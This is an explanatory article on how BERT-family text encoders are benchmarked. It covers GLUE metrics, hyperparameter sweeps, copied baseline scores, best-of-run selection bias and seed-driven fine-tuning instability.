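# Comparing BERT-family encoders across many benchmark tasks, and what the results can show

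## What a comparison of encoders consists of

In October 2018, researchers at Google released BERT, a neural network for processing text. It takes in a whole passage at once and returns a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. Networks that work this way are called encoders, and they don't generate text. People attach a small component to an encoder and train the two together to sort messages, pick out names, find answers in a document or match a query to a page. Many research groups have since built successors to BERT. They usually present a new model with a claim that it is better and a table of results, which has a row for each model, a column for each benchmark task and an average at the end.

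Encoders get less attention than chatbots but are used for a great deal of routine work. *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) reports more than a billion encoder downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, against 397 million for text-generating models. Cost explains much of this. Building FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text, required filtering 15 trillion tokens for quality. Using a large generative model for the annotations and a BERT-type encoder for most of the filtering cost about $60,000. Filtering with even a cheap generative model would have cost over $1 million.

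### From pretraining to a task head

An encoder first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token starts out as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers that mix in information from the other tokens, so "bank" ends up with one vector in "river bank" and another in "bank loan". This information can come from tokens on either side, whereas in a decoder, the kind of network behind GPT and other chatbots, it can come only from earlier tokens. BERT came in two sizes, which later papers kept as standard size categories. The base model has 12 layers, 768 numbers per token and 110 million parameters, and the large model has 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per token and 340 million parameters.

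Training happens in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses unlabelled text and takes most of the compute. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. Their main method was masked language modelling (MLM), which hides some tokens and trains the network to predict them. For example, given "my dog is" followed by a blank, the network should assign a high probability to "hairy". They picked 15% of the tokens at random, then replaced 80% of these with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They didn't use the blank marker every time because it never appears in real use, and the network should not depend on it.

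In a later method, replaced-token detection (RTD), a small helper network fills the blanks with plausible words. The encoder then predicts whether each token is the original or a substitute. ELECTRA introduced this method, and *DeBERTaV3* (2021) replaced MLM with RTD in an existing encoder, DeBERTa.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, the pretrained network trains further on the labelled examples of one task. Pretraining BERT took four days for each size, on 16 specialised chips for base and 64 for large, while fine-tuning takes an hour or less on a single cloud machine. Each task gets its own fine-tuned copy, so the eight task scores in a row come from eight networks that share a starting point.

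What changes from task to task is the head, a small output layer on top of the encoder. Its form follows the form of the answer:

- For one label per text, or per pair of texts, BERT places a special token at the start of the input, and the head turns that token's final vector into a probability for each label. With two labels at base size this adds 1,536 weights to the 110 million already there.
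- For one label per token, as in finding names or tagging parts of speech, a head of the same kind runs on every word's vector. Where a word consists of several tokens, Devlin and colleagues used the first.
- For an answer span, the head learns two vectors, $S$ for the start and $E$ for the end. If $T_i$ is the final vector of token $i$, the span from $i$ to $j$ gets the score $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, and the highest-scoring span with $j \ge i$ is the answer.
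- For a similarity score, the head outputs a single number, and fine-tuning pulls that number towards the ratings that people gave.

### The metrics

Benchmark makers divide their labelled examples into a training set for fine-tuning, a development set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final score. Many papers still report development-set scores. A metric reduces the model's answers on either set to one number.

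Accuracy is the share of examples with the right label:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{total}}$$

The entailment task RTE has 277 development examples. A model that gets 242 of them right scores 87.4%.

Accuracy is a poor guide when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose that 7 of 10 sentences are acceptable English and 3 are not. A model that answers "acceptable" every time is right 70% of the time and has learned nothing. Matthews correlation corrects for this. With $TP$ and $TN$ for correct positive and negative answers, and $FP$ and $FN$ for false ones,

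$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a test set has 7 acceptable sentences and 3 unacceptable ones. A model that always answers "acceptable" has an accuracy of 70%, but its MCC is set to 0 by convention because the formula's denominator is zero. A second model correctly labels 6 of the acceptable sentences and 1 of the unacceptable ones. Its accuracy is also 70%, but its MCC is $(6 \cdot 1 - 2 \cdot 1)/\sqrt{8 \cdot 7 \cdot 3 \cdot 2} \approx 0.22$.

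F1 combines precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of the true positives that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Named-entity recognition is scored by whole names. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, count an entity as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. Their sample sentence, "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad.", contains an organisation, a person and a location. Suppose a model finds "U.N." as an organisation, marks "official Ekeus" as the person and misses Baghdad. One of its two answers is right, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.40. Scored token by token, the same output has five of seven labels correct, counting the full stop. Part-of-speech tagging uses this more lenient measure,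 accuracy per word.

Similarity tasks compare the model's numbers $x_i$ with human ratings $y_i$. Pearson correlation measures how close the two come to a straight-line relation:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman correlation is the Pearson formula applied to ranks, so only the order counts. If people rate three sentence pairs 1, 3 and 5 and the model outputs 2.0, 2.3 and 4.7, the two orders match and Spearman is 1, while Pearson is 0.91. Neither correlation drops if every prediction is one point too high.

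In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) defined two metrics for answer spans. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. Span F1 gives partial credit by treating the predicted and reference answers as bags of words. For example, if the prediction is "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough", exact match is 0. Both predicted words occur in the reference, so precision is 1. They cover two of the reference's four words (without "the"), so recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67. If a question has several references, the best match counts, and the dataset score is the mean over questions.

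Tables multiply all of these scores by 100 and print them side by side, which hides how different the scales are. Always giving the same answer, whether "acceptable" or "unacceptable", scores 0 in a Matthews correlation column. In the paraphrase dataset MRPC, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "yes" scores about 68 in accuracy and 81 in F1.

### GLUE and the sets outside it

GLUE, the benchmark that appears most often in these tables, is a collection of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Its overall score is a macro-average, the mean of the task scores, so each task counts equally whatever its size. If a task has two metrics, their mean goes into the average. To get a test score, researchers upload their model's answers to a website, which scores them. The sizes below come from Hugging Face's dataset card for the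 collection, *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)*.

| Task | What it asks | Metric | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | Matthews correlation | 8,551 | 1,043 | 1,063 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | Accuracy | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 |
| MRPC | Do these two sentences from the news mean the same? | Accuracy, F1 | 3,668 | 408 | 1,725 |
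| STS-B | How similar in meaning are these two sentences? | Pearson, Spearman | 5,749 | 1,500 | 1,379 |
| QQP | Do these two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing? | Accuracy, F1 | 363,846 | 40,430 | 390,965 |
| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | Accuracy | 392,702 | 9,815 + 9,832 | 9,796 + 9,847 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to this question? | Accuracy | 104,743 | 5,463 | 5,463 |
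| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? | Accuracy | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 |
| WNLI | Does a sentence entail the version with its pronoun filled in? | Accuracy | 635 | 71 | 146 |

MNLI has two development sets and two test sets. In each pair, the "matched" set contains the same kinds of text as the training data, and the "mismatched" set contains different kinds.

Most papers leave out WNLI. It is tiny, and some of its development examples reuse a training sentence with the opposite label, so a model that has memorised the training answer gets them wrong. In the test set, 65% of the examples share one label, and always giving that label scores 65.1. When Devlin and colleagues submitted BERT, every trained system on the leaderboard had scored below that. Their own entry gave the majority label for every WNLI example, and they left the task out of the average they printed. A "GLUE average"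 in an encoder paper is therefore usually an average over eight tasks.

Three other datasets appear often. CoNLL-2003 tests named-entity recognition on Reuters news, with four entity types and an English test set of 3,684 sentences containing 5,648 names. Universal Dependencies is a collection of grammatically annotated sentences in more than a hundred languages, with one shared set of part-of-speech tags. SQuAD tests whether a model can find answer spans in Wikipedia paragraphs, and version 1.1 has 10,570 development questions. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced version 2.0, which has 11,873 development questions, about half of them with no answer in the paragraph. A model gets full marks on an unanswerable question if it declines to answer and zero otherwise, so a program that always declines gets an F1 of 48.9 on the test set.

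### How BERT set the pattern

Before BERT, a strong result in question answering or entity recognition often came from a network designed for that one task. Devlin and colleagues took one pretrained network, added a minimal head for each task, and reported the best results at the time on eleven tasks: the eight usual GLUE tasks, both versions of SQuAD, and SWAG, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a sentence. The large model averaged 82.1 on GLUE, compared with 75.1 for OpenAI's GPT, the strongest earlier system. On the official leaderboard, which includes WNLI, the scores were 80.5 and 72.8. BERT also beat the previous best on SQuAD 2.0 by 5.1 points of F1 and GPT on SWAG by 8.3 points of accuracy.

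BERT's lead over GPT on GLUE was large and consistent enough that few readers needed a significance test to believe it. BERT-base, which was built to match GPT in size, scored 4.5 points higher on average and led on every task, by margins from 0.9 points on QQP to 10.4 on RTE. RTE has 3,000 test examples, so a 10.4-point lead is about 310 more correct answers. The GLUE test labels were hidden, and the BERT team submitted each of its two models only once.

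However, differences in training could also have affected the comparison with GPT. BERT had seen about four times as much text, and it used a learning rate chosen for each task, while GPT used the same one for every task. So Devlin and colleagues also trained a version of BERT that could look only to the left, using the same data and fine-tuning procedure. It scored 9 points lower on MRPC and 10 points lower on SQuAD 1.1 than an otherwise identical version that looked both ways, but only about half a point lower on SST-2. This is a controlled comparison, in which the models differ in only one factor, and it tied much of the gain to BERT's use of context from both sides.

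BERT-large did not get the best score on every task. On CoNLL-2003 it reached an F1 of 92.8, below the best published score of 93.1, and the paper called the result competitive.

### A margin of 0.3

Later encoders kept the format of the BERT paper while the margins shrank. ModernBERT, released in December 2024 by a team from the companies Answer.AI and LightOn with several partners, best shows the difficulty. It applies several techniques from recent large language models to encoders. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens, including program code, and accepts inputs of 8,192 tokens, while most earlier encoders stop at 512. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) reports GLUE averages at base size of 84.7 for BERT, 86.4 for its 2019 successor RoBERTa, 88.1 for DeBERTaV3 and 88.4 for ModernBERT. The paper states that ModernBERT-base "surpasses all existing base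 models" and is the first model trained with MLM to do so.

The task-by-task scores, all on development sets, are less one-sided than that sentence suggests, with each model ahead on four tasks. ModernBERT leads on RTE (87.4 against 83.8), MRPC (92.2 against 89.5), SST-2 and STS-B. DeBERTaV3 leads on CoLA (69.2 against 65.1), QQP, QNLI and MNLI, where it scores 90.0 against the roughly 89 implied by ModernBERT's average. DeBERTaV3's eight printed scores average 88.3, not the reported 88.1, which would cut ModernBERT's overall lead to between 0.1 and 0.2 points.

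Whether these numbers make ModernBERT "better" depends on what "better" means. In the narrowest sense, it means only that ModernBERT's average score was higher on these development sets. Counting is enough to establish that, but it tells us little. The 3.6-point gap on RTE amounts to ten of 277 examples, and those ten examples add 0.45 points to the eight-task average, more than the whole reported margin.

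Readers usually take the claim to mean that ModernBERT would also score higher on new sentences of the same kinds, and after fine-tuning again with a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run). The 0.3 difference in average score cannot establish this by itself. One would also have to know how much the average varies when the same models are tested on different sentences or fine-tuned with different seeds.

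A claim about design goes further, since it attributes the gain to something in how ModernBERT is built. Warner and colleagues called their result surprising because researchers had thought RTD, which DeBERTaV3 uses, the stronger training method for tasks like these. *DeBERTaV3* supports that view, reporting that replacing MLM with RTD in DeBERTa raised accuracy on MNLI by 2.5 points and F1 on SQuAD 2.0 by 3.8. But ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3 differ in architecture, training data and vocabulary as well as in training method, and the two GLUE averages cannot show which difference produced the gain. Researchers have since trained both designs on the same data to find out. *Which \*BERT?*, a survey of encoders by Xia, Wu and Van Durme (2020), points out that a benchmark score also depends on the quality of the fine-tuning, and cites a case in which a better fine-tuning method lifted a supposedly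 weaker model above stronger ones on GLUE.

The broadest claim is that an encoder is suited to general use. The announcement of ModernBERT calls it "the one model you can use for all your encoder-based tasks", and bases this on speed, memory use, code and document retrieval (where DeBERTaV3 does badly) as much as on GLUE. It also says that ModernBERT is the first base-size model to beat DeBERTaV3 on GLUE, and that it "slightly lags" DeBERTaV3 in language understanding. Both statements can be true, because DeBERTaV3 leads by 91.4 to 90.4 at large size. Neither is much help to someone choosing an encoder to sort insurance claims. Xia and colleagues advise people making such a choice to look first at the scores on the task at hand.

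## How each score is produced and selected

The score for a task usually comes from the best of dozens of fine-tuning runs. The number of runs, the method of choosing among them and the examples used for scoring differ from paper to paper. Some of these choices change scores by more than the margins between models in the tables.

### From a pretrained encoder to one number

UltraBERT, a pair of encoders from October 2026, is a typical case. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, arrived at its score on the entailment task RTE as follows:

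1. They fine-tuned the encoder on MNLI, a much larger entailment task, and kept the network that did best there. RTE training started from this network instead of the pretrained encoder.
2. They fine-tuned that network on RTE's training set with 54 different settings, a procedure called a sweep. The settings combined six learning rates (how far the weights move at each update), three batch sizes (how many examples go into an update) and three numbers of epochs (passes through the training set).
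3. They ran the whole sweep with four seeds, which makes 216 runs.
4. During each run they scored the network on the development set at intervals and kept the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights.
5. For each seed they took the highest of the 54 development scores. The median of these four numbers went into the table.

The reported RTE score comes from the same 277 development examples used to choose the checkpoint and the settings. A run that happens to suit those examples is more likely to be selected from the sweep, so its score tends to be higher than the same network would get on new examples.

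For each task, the BERT team tried four learning rates, chose the one that scored best on the development set, and then got a score on a separate test set from the GLUE website. The later papers compared below report development-set scores instead.

### Six protocols for one benchmark

*RoBERTa* (2019) kept BERT's architecture and changed how it was trained. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, introduced Ettin, a family of models that reproduces ModernBERT's recipe with public data. Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, trained two small encoders with RTD and an additional task that makes the encoder retain more about neighbouring words. All of them report GLUE scores, but they produced them in different ways:

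| Encoder | Settings per task | Seeds | Number reported | Set | Metric for MRPC; STS-B | RTE, MRPC and STS-B start from MNLI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | 4 | Several for the large model on small tasks | Score of the run that did best on development data | Test | F1; Spearman | No |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 6 | 5 | Median over seeds | Development | Not labelled | No, except for test scores |
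| ModernBERT (2024) | 48 | Not stated | Best | Development | Not labelled | Yes |
| Ettin (2025) | 160 | Not stated | Best | Development | Not labelled | Yes |
| UltraBERT (October 2026) | 54 on small tasks, 18 on large ones | 4 on small tasks | Median over seeds of each seed's best | Development | Accuracy; Pearson | Yes |
| ModernELECTRA (November 2026) | 40 | 1 | Best | Development | Mean of accuracy and F1; Spearman | Yes, from a blend of MNLI-trained and pretrained weights |

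The last column matters most for RTE. An encoder that starts from MNLI has already been trained on about 158 times as many labelled entailment examples as RTE's training set contains. Starting from MNLI is a sensible way to build a good RTE classifier, and *RoBERTa* reports that it helped on RTE, MRPC and STS-B. But the resulting RTE score no longer shows how well an encoder learns from a small dataset.

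Starting from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI also makes some comparisons uneven. Warner and colleagues print ModernBERT scores that have this start beside RoBERTa development scores that use only each task's own training data. On RTE, ModernBERT-base gets 87.4 and RoBERTa-base 78.7. Averaged over all eight tasks, ModernBERT leads by 2.1 points, and 1.4 of those come from RTE, MRPC and STS-B, the three tasks with different starting points. Some of that 1.4 may be due to a better encoder, but it's impossible to tell how much from these scores.

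The metric differences are smaller but easy to miss, because every paper labels the column just "MRPC". Shtopko and colleagues report 91.8, the mean of accuracy and F1, for their 31-million-parameter English encoder. Next to it they print 89.7 for the Ettin model of similar size, a score copied from Weller and colleagues. The copied score is probably plain accuracy. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a larger Ettin model, they measured an accuracy of 92.2, close to the 92.6 that Weller and colleagues had published for it, whereas F1 would have been about two points higher.

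F1 is usually higher than accuracy on MRPC because most of its pairs are paraphrases. If the ModernELECTRA model's errors divide evenly between false positives and false negatives, a mean of 91.8 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90.5 and an F1 of about 93.1. Using accuracy instead of the mean then shrinks its lead over Ettin on MRPC from 2.1 points to 0.8. This reduces its 2.5-point lead in the eight-task average by only about 0.16 points. A mismatch of this size would matter much more in a comparison like ModernBERT's with DeBERTaV3, where the margin is 0.3 points.

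### How much the best run overstates

Suppose that a team makes $n$ fine-tuning runs which are all equally good, so that their development scores differ only by luck. The scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The expected value of the highest score is

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + c_n s$$

where $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.2 for 5 runs, 2.2 for 40, 2.3 for 54 and 2.7 for 160. If the true score is 85.0 and $s$ is one point, a sweep of ModernELECTRA's size will report about 87.2 on average, and one sweep of UltraBERT's size about 87.3. Most of the inflation comes from the first few dozen runs, and after that $c_n$ grows slowly.

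Taking the median over four seeds, as Park and colleagues did, protects against one unusually lucky seed but doesn't remove this bias, because each of the four scores is already the best of 54. Averaging over seeds before choosing the settings would reduce the bias, because an average of four independent runs has half the standard deviation of a single run.

The assumption of equal quality ignores several things, most importantly that some settings are better than others. A learning rate that is far too high ruins a run, and a sweep works partly by finding a setting that is better on any data. A seed can also produce a truly better network, which the team can then keep and use. Some of the gap between the best run and the average run is therefore real, and calling all of it luck exaggerates the bias. Poor settings also reduce the number of serious candidates, but if half of the 54 settings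 have no chance of winning, $c_n$ falls only from 2.3 to 2.0.

The runs aren't independent either. Runs with the same seed can share their data order and the starting weights of the head, so a lucky seed may raise many scores together. If half of the variance in scores is common to all 54 runs, the expected excess drops from $2.3s$ to about $1.6s$. The scores also aren't normally distributed. Failed runs stretch the lower tail, which increases $s$ without raising the best score. Multiplying 2.3 by an $s$ computed from a sweep with several failed runs therefore gives too large a correction.

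The inflation biases a comparison if it differs between the two models. With equal budgets and equal $s$, it cancels on average. With unequal $s$, a sweep favours the less stable model. Suppose encoder A has a true score of 86.0 and an $s$ of 0.5, while encoder B has a true score of 85.5 and an $s$ of 1.0. The best of 54 runs is expected to be about 87.1 for A and 87.8 for B, so the worse encoder ranks higher. The next section covers how large $s$ is for actual encoders.

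Shtopko and colleagues give a rough measurement of the effect on XTREME, a benchmark in which models train on English and are tested in other languages. They tried just five learning rates and chose among them using only English development data. Their multilingual encoder averaged 67.8 over the 26 languages it had seen in pretraining. Choosing the learning rate on the test data instead raised the average to 68.7. Three other models gained 0.7 to 0.8 points, and the ranking stayed the same. Part of these gains may reflect real improvement, since the best learning rate for English may not be the best one for Finnish.

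Encoder teams select models differently even for the same benchmark. On BEIR, a collection of 15 search datasets, Park and colleagues tried ten learning rates and chose the one with the highest score, which they describe as measuring each encoder's "best attainable" performance. Warner and colleagues chose on four of the 15 datasets and reported the average over all 15. For their own retrieval comparison, Weller and colleagues chose on the development set of MS MARCO, the search dataset used for training, and then scored the chosen model on other datasets. Only Weller and colleagues' procedure estimates how well a model would perform on a new collection of documents. Park and colleagues' procedure can still rank encoders fairly, because they used it for every model in their table.

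### Scores as a function of the tuning budget

If the best score depends on the number of runs, it can be reported for every number of runs. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed doing this with a measure called expected validation performance, which is the development score a team can expect from its best run after trying $n$ randomly chosen settings. Plotting this measure against $n$ gives a curve for each model. Two models' curves can cross, with one model better after five runs and the other after fifty. Dodge and colleagues found several published comparisons whose conclusions would have changed with more or fewer runs.

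A team doesn't have to repeat its whole search to draw the curve. Given $N$ finished runs with scores sorted from lowest ($v_1$) to highest ($v_N$), the estimate is

$$\hat{V}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that $v_i$ is the highest of $n$ scores drawn with replacement from the $N$ scores. If three runs scored 84, 86 and 88, the estimate for $n = 1$ is their mean, 86. For $n = 2$, the bracketed terms are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, and the estimate is 86.9.

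Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) criticised this estimator in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. Drawing with replacement can pick the same run twice, whereas a team that trains a second time gets a new run, so the estimate is too low on average. Their unbiased alternative uses only sets of different runs. In the example, the three possible pairs have maxima of 86, 88 and 88, which average 87.3 instead of 86.9. The bias is worst when $n$ is close to $N$. With 40 runs, 36% of the samples of 40 drawn with replacement leave out the top run.

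In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that the unbiased estimator varies more from sample to sample than biased ones. In their tests, biased estimators led to fewer wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. So the original, biased formula estimates the exact height of a curve poorly but can still be useful for comparing two curves.

Both versions assume that the team picks settings at random, whereas most of the encoder sweeps above work through a fixed grid. Both also describe development scores, so a high point on the curve partly reflects luck, like any other best-of-$n$ score. But a curve does show the budget behind each score. The encoder papers report one number per task, which corresponds to a single point on such a curve, and the points for different models often lie at different budgets.

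### Rows copied from earlier papers

The budgets differ mainly because teams often copy older models' scores instead of running those models again. Warner and colleagues copied the baseline rows in their GLUE table from six earlier papers. The row for DeBERTaV3-base comes from a 2024 paper by Qiang and colleagues, who developed neither DeBERTaV3 nor ModernBERT.

The same copied scores can also appear in several papers. The BERT-base scores in the ModernBERT table first appeared in the paper on MosaicBERT, an encoder from 2023. Weller and colleagues and Shtopko and colleagues include the same eight numbers in their tables, and Park and colleagues use the average of the eight. The score of 84.7 for BERT-base in all these papers therefore comes from one set of results, and its repetition is not evidence that anyone else can reproduce them.

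Copying a model's reported scores can be more generous to it than rerunning the evaluation. Warner and colleagues ran their own sweep on GTE-en-MLM, a competing encoder, but got inconsistent results, so they printed the scores its developers had reported to avoid making it look worse than it was.

Copying scores can leave the compared models with unequal tuning budgets, as in the comparison of Ettin with ModernBERT. At base size, Ettin leads 88.9 to 88.4. The Ettin scores are the best of 160 settings per task, while the ModernBERT scores, copied unchanged, are the best of 48. If all settings were equally good, the larger sweep would add about $0.4s$ to Ettin's score. With an $s$ of 0.5 points on the average task, that would account for 0.2 points of the 0.5-point lead.

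Weller and colleagues added a higher learning rate to the search and argue that this doesn't affect the older models, whose best learning rates were all lower. But on four of the eight tasks, ModernBERT-base did best with the highest learning rate its developers tried, so an even higher one might have done better. The argument also doesn't cover the new grid's extra batch size and longer training.

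Shtopko and colleagues write that they follow the Ettin protocol, but they tried 40 settings per task for ModernELECTRA, against Ettin's 160. Here the difference in budget favours Ettin by about $0.5s$, so it can't explain why ModernELECTRA scores higher. Their blended MNLI start might explain some of the lead, because it could help on RTE, MRPC and STS-B, and the copied Ettin scores were produced without it. They also warn against reading much into differences of a few tenths of a point.

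Park and colleagues took the most careful approach. They copied most of their GLUE baselines, but also fine-tuned two Ettin models with their own protocol to check the published scores. The averages agreed within 0.2 points at both sizes, with the new runs slightly lower, so copying Ettin's scores gave UltraBERT no advantage. Scores on individual tasks differed more. For the 395-million-parameter Ettin, the RTE score was 92.8 in the original paper and 91.7 in the new runs, a difference of three examples.

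This check is more reassuring at base size, where UltraBERT leads Ettin by 0.6 points, three times the largest discrepancy. At the larger size, UltraBERT scores 91.0 and Ettin 90.8, a lead no bigger than the difference between two teams' results for the same Ettin model. The lead is 0.4 points against Park and colleagues' own Ettin runs, which average 90.6. The check covers only Ettin, and the RoBERTa row in the same table still comes from runs without the MNLI start.

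### Whether sweeps are fair

The usual argument for a sweep is that it gives every model its best chance, and encoders do need different settings. ModernBERT-large did best with a learning rate of 0.00001 on SST-2 and 0.00008 on MRPC. On QQP, the base model needed ten epochs and the large model two. When Weller and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v2 for search, training failed at every learning rate in their sweep. They got a usable model only after lowering the rate and lengthening the warm-up at the start of training. If all models used the same settings, a table would partly rank them by how well those settings suited them.

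This is a good argument for tuning every model, but it doesn't justify comparing a new encoder's best score out of 160 with an older one's best out of 48, or reporting the score on the same examples used to select the winner. Equal sweeps can take a lot of compute, though. Weller and colleagues left the largest DeBERTa-v2 model out of their main comparison because of its size and because it was too slow for a comparable search.

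A best-of-sweep score shows how well an encoder can do when someone tunes it thoroughly. A company that fine-tunes a model once, with the settings from a tutorial, should expect a lower score. It may even be better off with an encoder that scores slightly lower at its best but rarely fails.

It is often easy to choose a setting on one set of data and measure its score on another. For MultiCoNER v2, a named-entity benchmark, Park and colleagues ran each setting with three seeds, chose the setting with the best average on 871 development sentences, and reported its score on 249,980 test sentences. Where a benchmark has no usable test labels, a team can set aside some training data for the choice. For RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two answers, Park and colleagues held out 5% of their training pairs to pick the checkpoint. This method is harder to use on RTE,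 where holding out a tenth of the training set would leave only 249 examples for choosing among 54 settings and give the encoder fewer examples to learn from.

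## How much a score changes with the random seed

Seeds affect an encoder's scores at two stages. In fine-tuning, the seed fixes the starting weights of the new head and the order of the training examples. In pretraining, it fixes the starting weights of the whole encoder and the order of the text, so changing only the pretraining seed produces a different encoder. Most published comparisons use a single pretrained checkpoint of each model, and most research on seeds has covered only fine-tuning.

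### 2,100 runs of one encoder

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times, changing only the random seeds. One seed set the starting weights of the head, which holds only 0.0006% of the network's weights, and the other set the data order. They ran every combination of 25 values of each seed on MRPC, RTE and CoLA, and of 15 values of each on SST-2.

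The standard deviation across runs was 6.9 points on RTE, 6.1 on MRPC and 10.1 on CoLA, but only 0.3 on SST-2, which has far more training data. Much of the spread on the three small tasks came from failed runs, which scored about as well as a model that always predicts the most common label.

The best runs beat every earlier published score for the same model and settings. The top score rose from 70.4 to 77.3 on RTE and from 62.1 to 67.6 on CoLA. On MRPC, the best of 625 BERT runs scored 91.4, above the published scores of three newer encoders, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which had not been run that many times. On all four tasks, the expected best score was still rising at the largest number of runs. Failing runs could often be identified early, so a team could save compute by stopping them. With enough compute for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best strategy was to start 41 and continue only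 the 11 most promising after 30% of the training.

Starting weights and data order mattered about equally, and most of the spread depended on the particular combination of the two. On RTE, the standard deviation was 6.6 points with the starting weights fixed, 6.7 with the data order fixed, and 6.9 with both free to vary, so fixing either one removed less than a tenth of the variance. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern in pretraining 300-million-parameter language models. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 with both sources varying, 0.0076 with only the starting weights varying, and 0.0072 with only the data order varying.

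Dodge and colleagues also concluded that some seeds are better than others, because the best and worst seeds differed significantly in all eight of their tests. Five of those results are weak evidence, because the seeds were picked for being the extremes. The best and worst of 25 equally good seeds would typically differ with a p-value a little under 0.01, and these five p-values lie between 0.003 and 0.033. The other three are much smaller and harder to dismiss. One set of starting weights also came first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST-2, which is unlikely to be luck.

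### Why runs fail

Two papers from 2020 traced many of the failures to a missing step in the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. BERT's optimiser is a version of Adam, which keeps running averages of the gradient $g_t$ and of its square:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t \qquad v_t = 0.999\,v_{t-1} + 0.001\,g_t^2$$

Each update is proportional to $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, but $v_t$ takes much longer to catch up, so the ratio is too large. Standard Adam corrects this by multiplying the learning rate by

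$$\frac{\sqrt{1-0.999^t}}{1-0.9^t}$$

Adam's bias correction multiplies the update by a factor of 0.15 at the tenth update, 0.31 at the hundredth and 0.80 at the thousandth. BERT's original code left this correction out, which made the tenth update about 6.5 times too large. Three epochs at a batch size of 32 take some 37,000 updates on MNLI, so the error fades early in the run. RTE gets only 234 updates, so they are too large throughout the run.

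Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, found that several popular libraries had copied the omission. They fine-tuned BERT-large with 50 seeds, with and without the correction. Without it, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing.

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) reports that in failed runs the training loss stays at the level of random guessing, and the gradients in the lower layers shrink almost to nothing, so those layers stop learning. Earlier papers had attributed failed runs to small training sets. To test this, Mosbach et al. cut MRPC, CoLA and QNLI to 1,000 training examples each. Many more runs failed with three epochs of training, but nearly all the extra failures disappeared when the models were trained for as many updates as on the full dataset, so the extra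 failures came from too few updates rather than too few examples.

Their remedy was to restore the correction and train for 20 epochs instead of three. They compared it with the original settings over 25 seeds:

| Task | Standard deviation | Mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 4.5 → 2.7 | 50.9 → 67.3 | 67.5 → 71.1 |
| MRPC (F1) | 3.9 → 0.8 | 84.0 → 90.3 | 91.2 → 91.7 |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation) | 25.6 → 1.8 | 45.6 → 62.1 | 64.6 → 65.3 |

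The means rose by 6 to 17 points, while the best runs on MRPC and CoLA improved by less than one point. A table of best scores therefore hides most of the instability. The standard deviation can hide it too, as on RTE, where it was only 4.5 under the original settings because most runs failed in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning for longer and resetting the top layers to random weights beforehand. With the corrected Adam, the two changes together raised the mean RTE score from 69.5 to 73.1 and cut the standard deviation from 2.5 to 1.3, but on CoLA they improved neither the mean nor the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues then retested several published methods for stabilising fine-tuning and found that they helped less once Adam was corrected, apparently because some of them had been compensating for the optimiser error.

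Du and Nguyen (2023) found in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* that, even with the corrected Adam, 9 to 13 of every 20 runs of BERT-large and RoBERTa-large still failed at higher learning rates. Model size also matters, since Mosbach and colleagues saw no such instability in BERT-base.

### The variation that remains

Even among successful runs, scores differ. Mosbach and colleagues found that networks with the same near-zero training loss can have noticeably different development accuracy.

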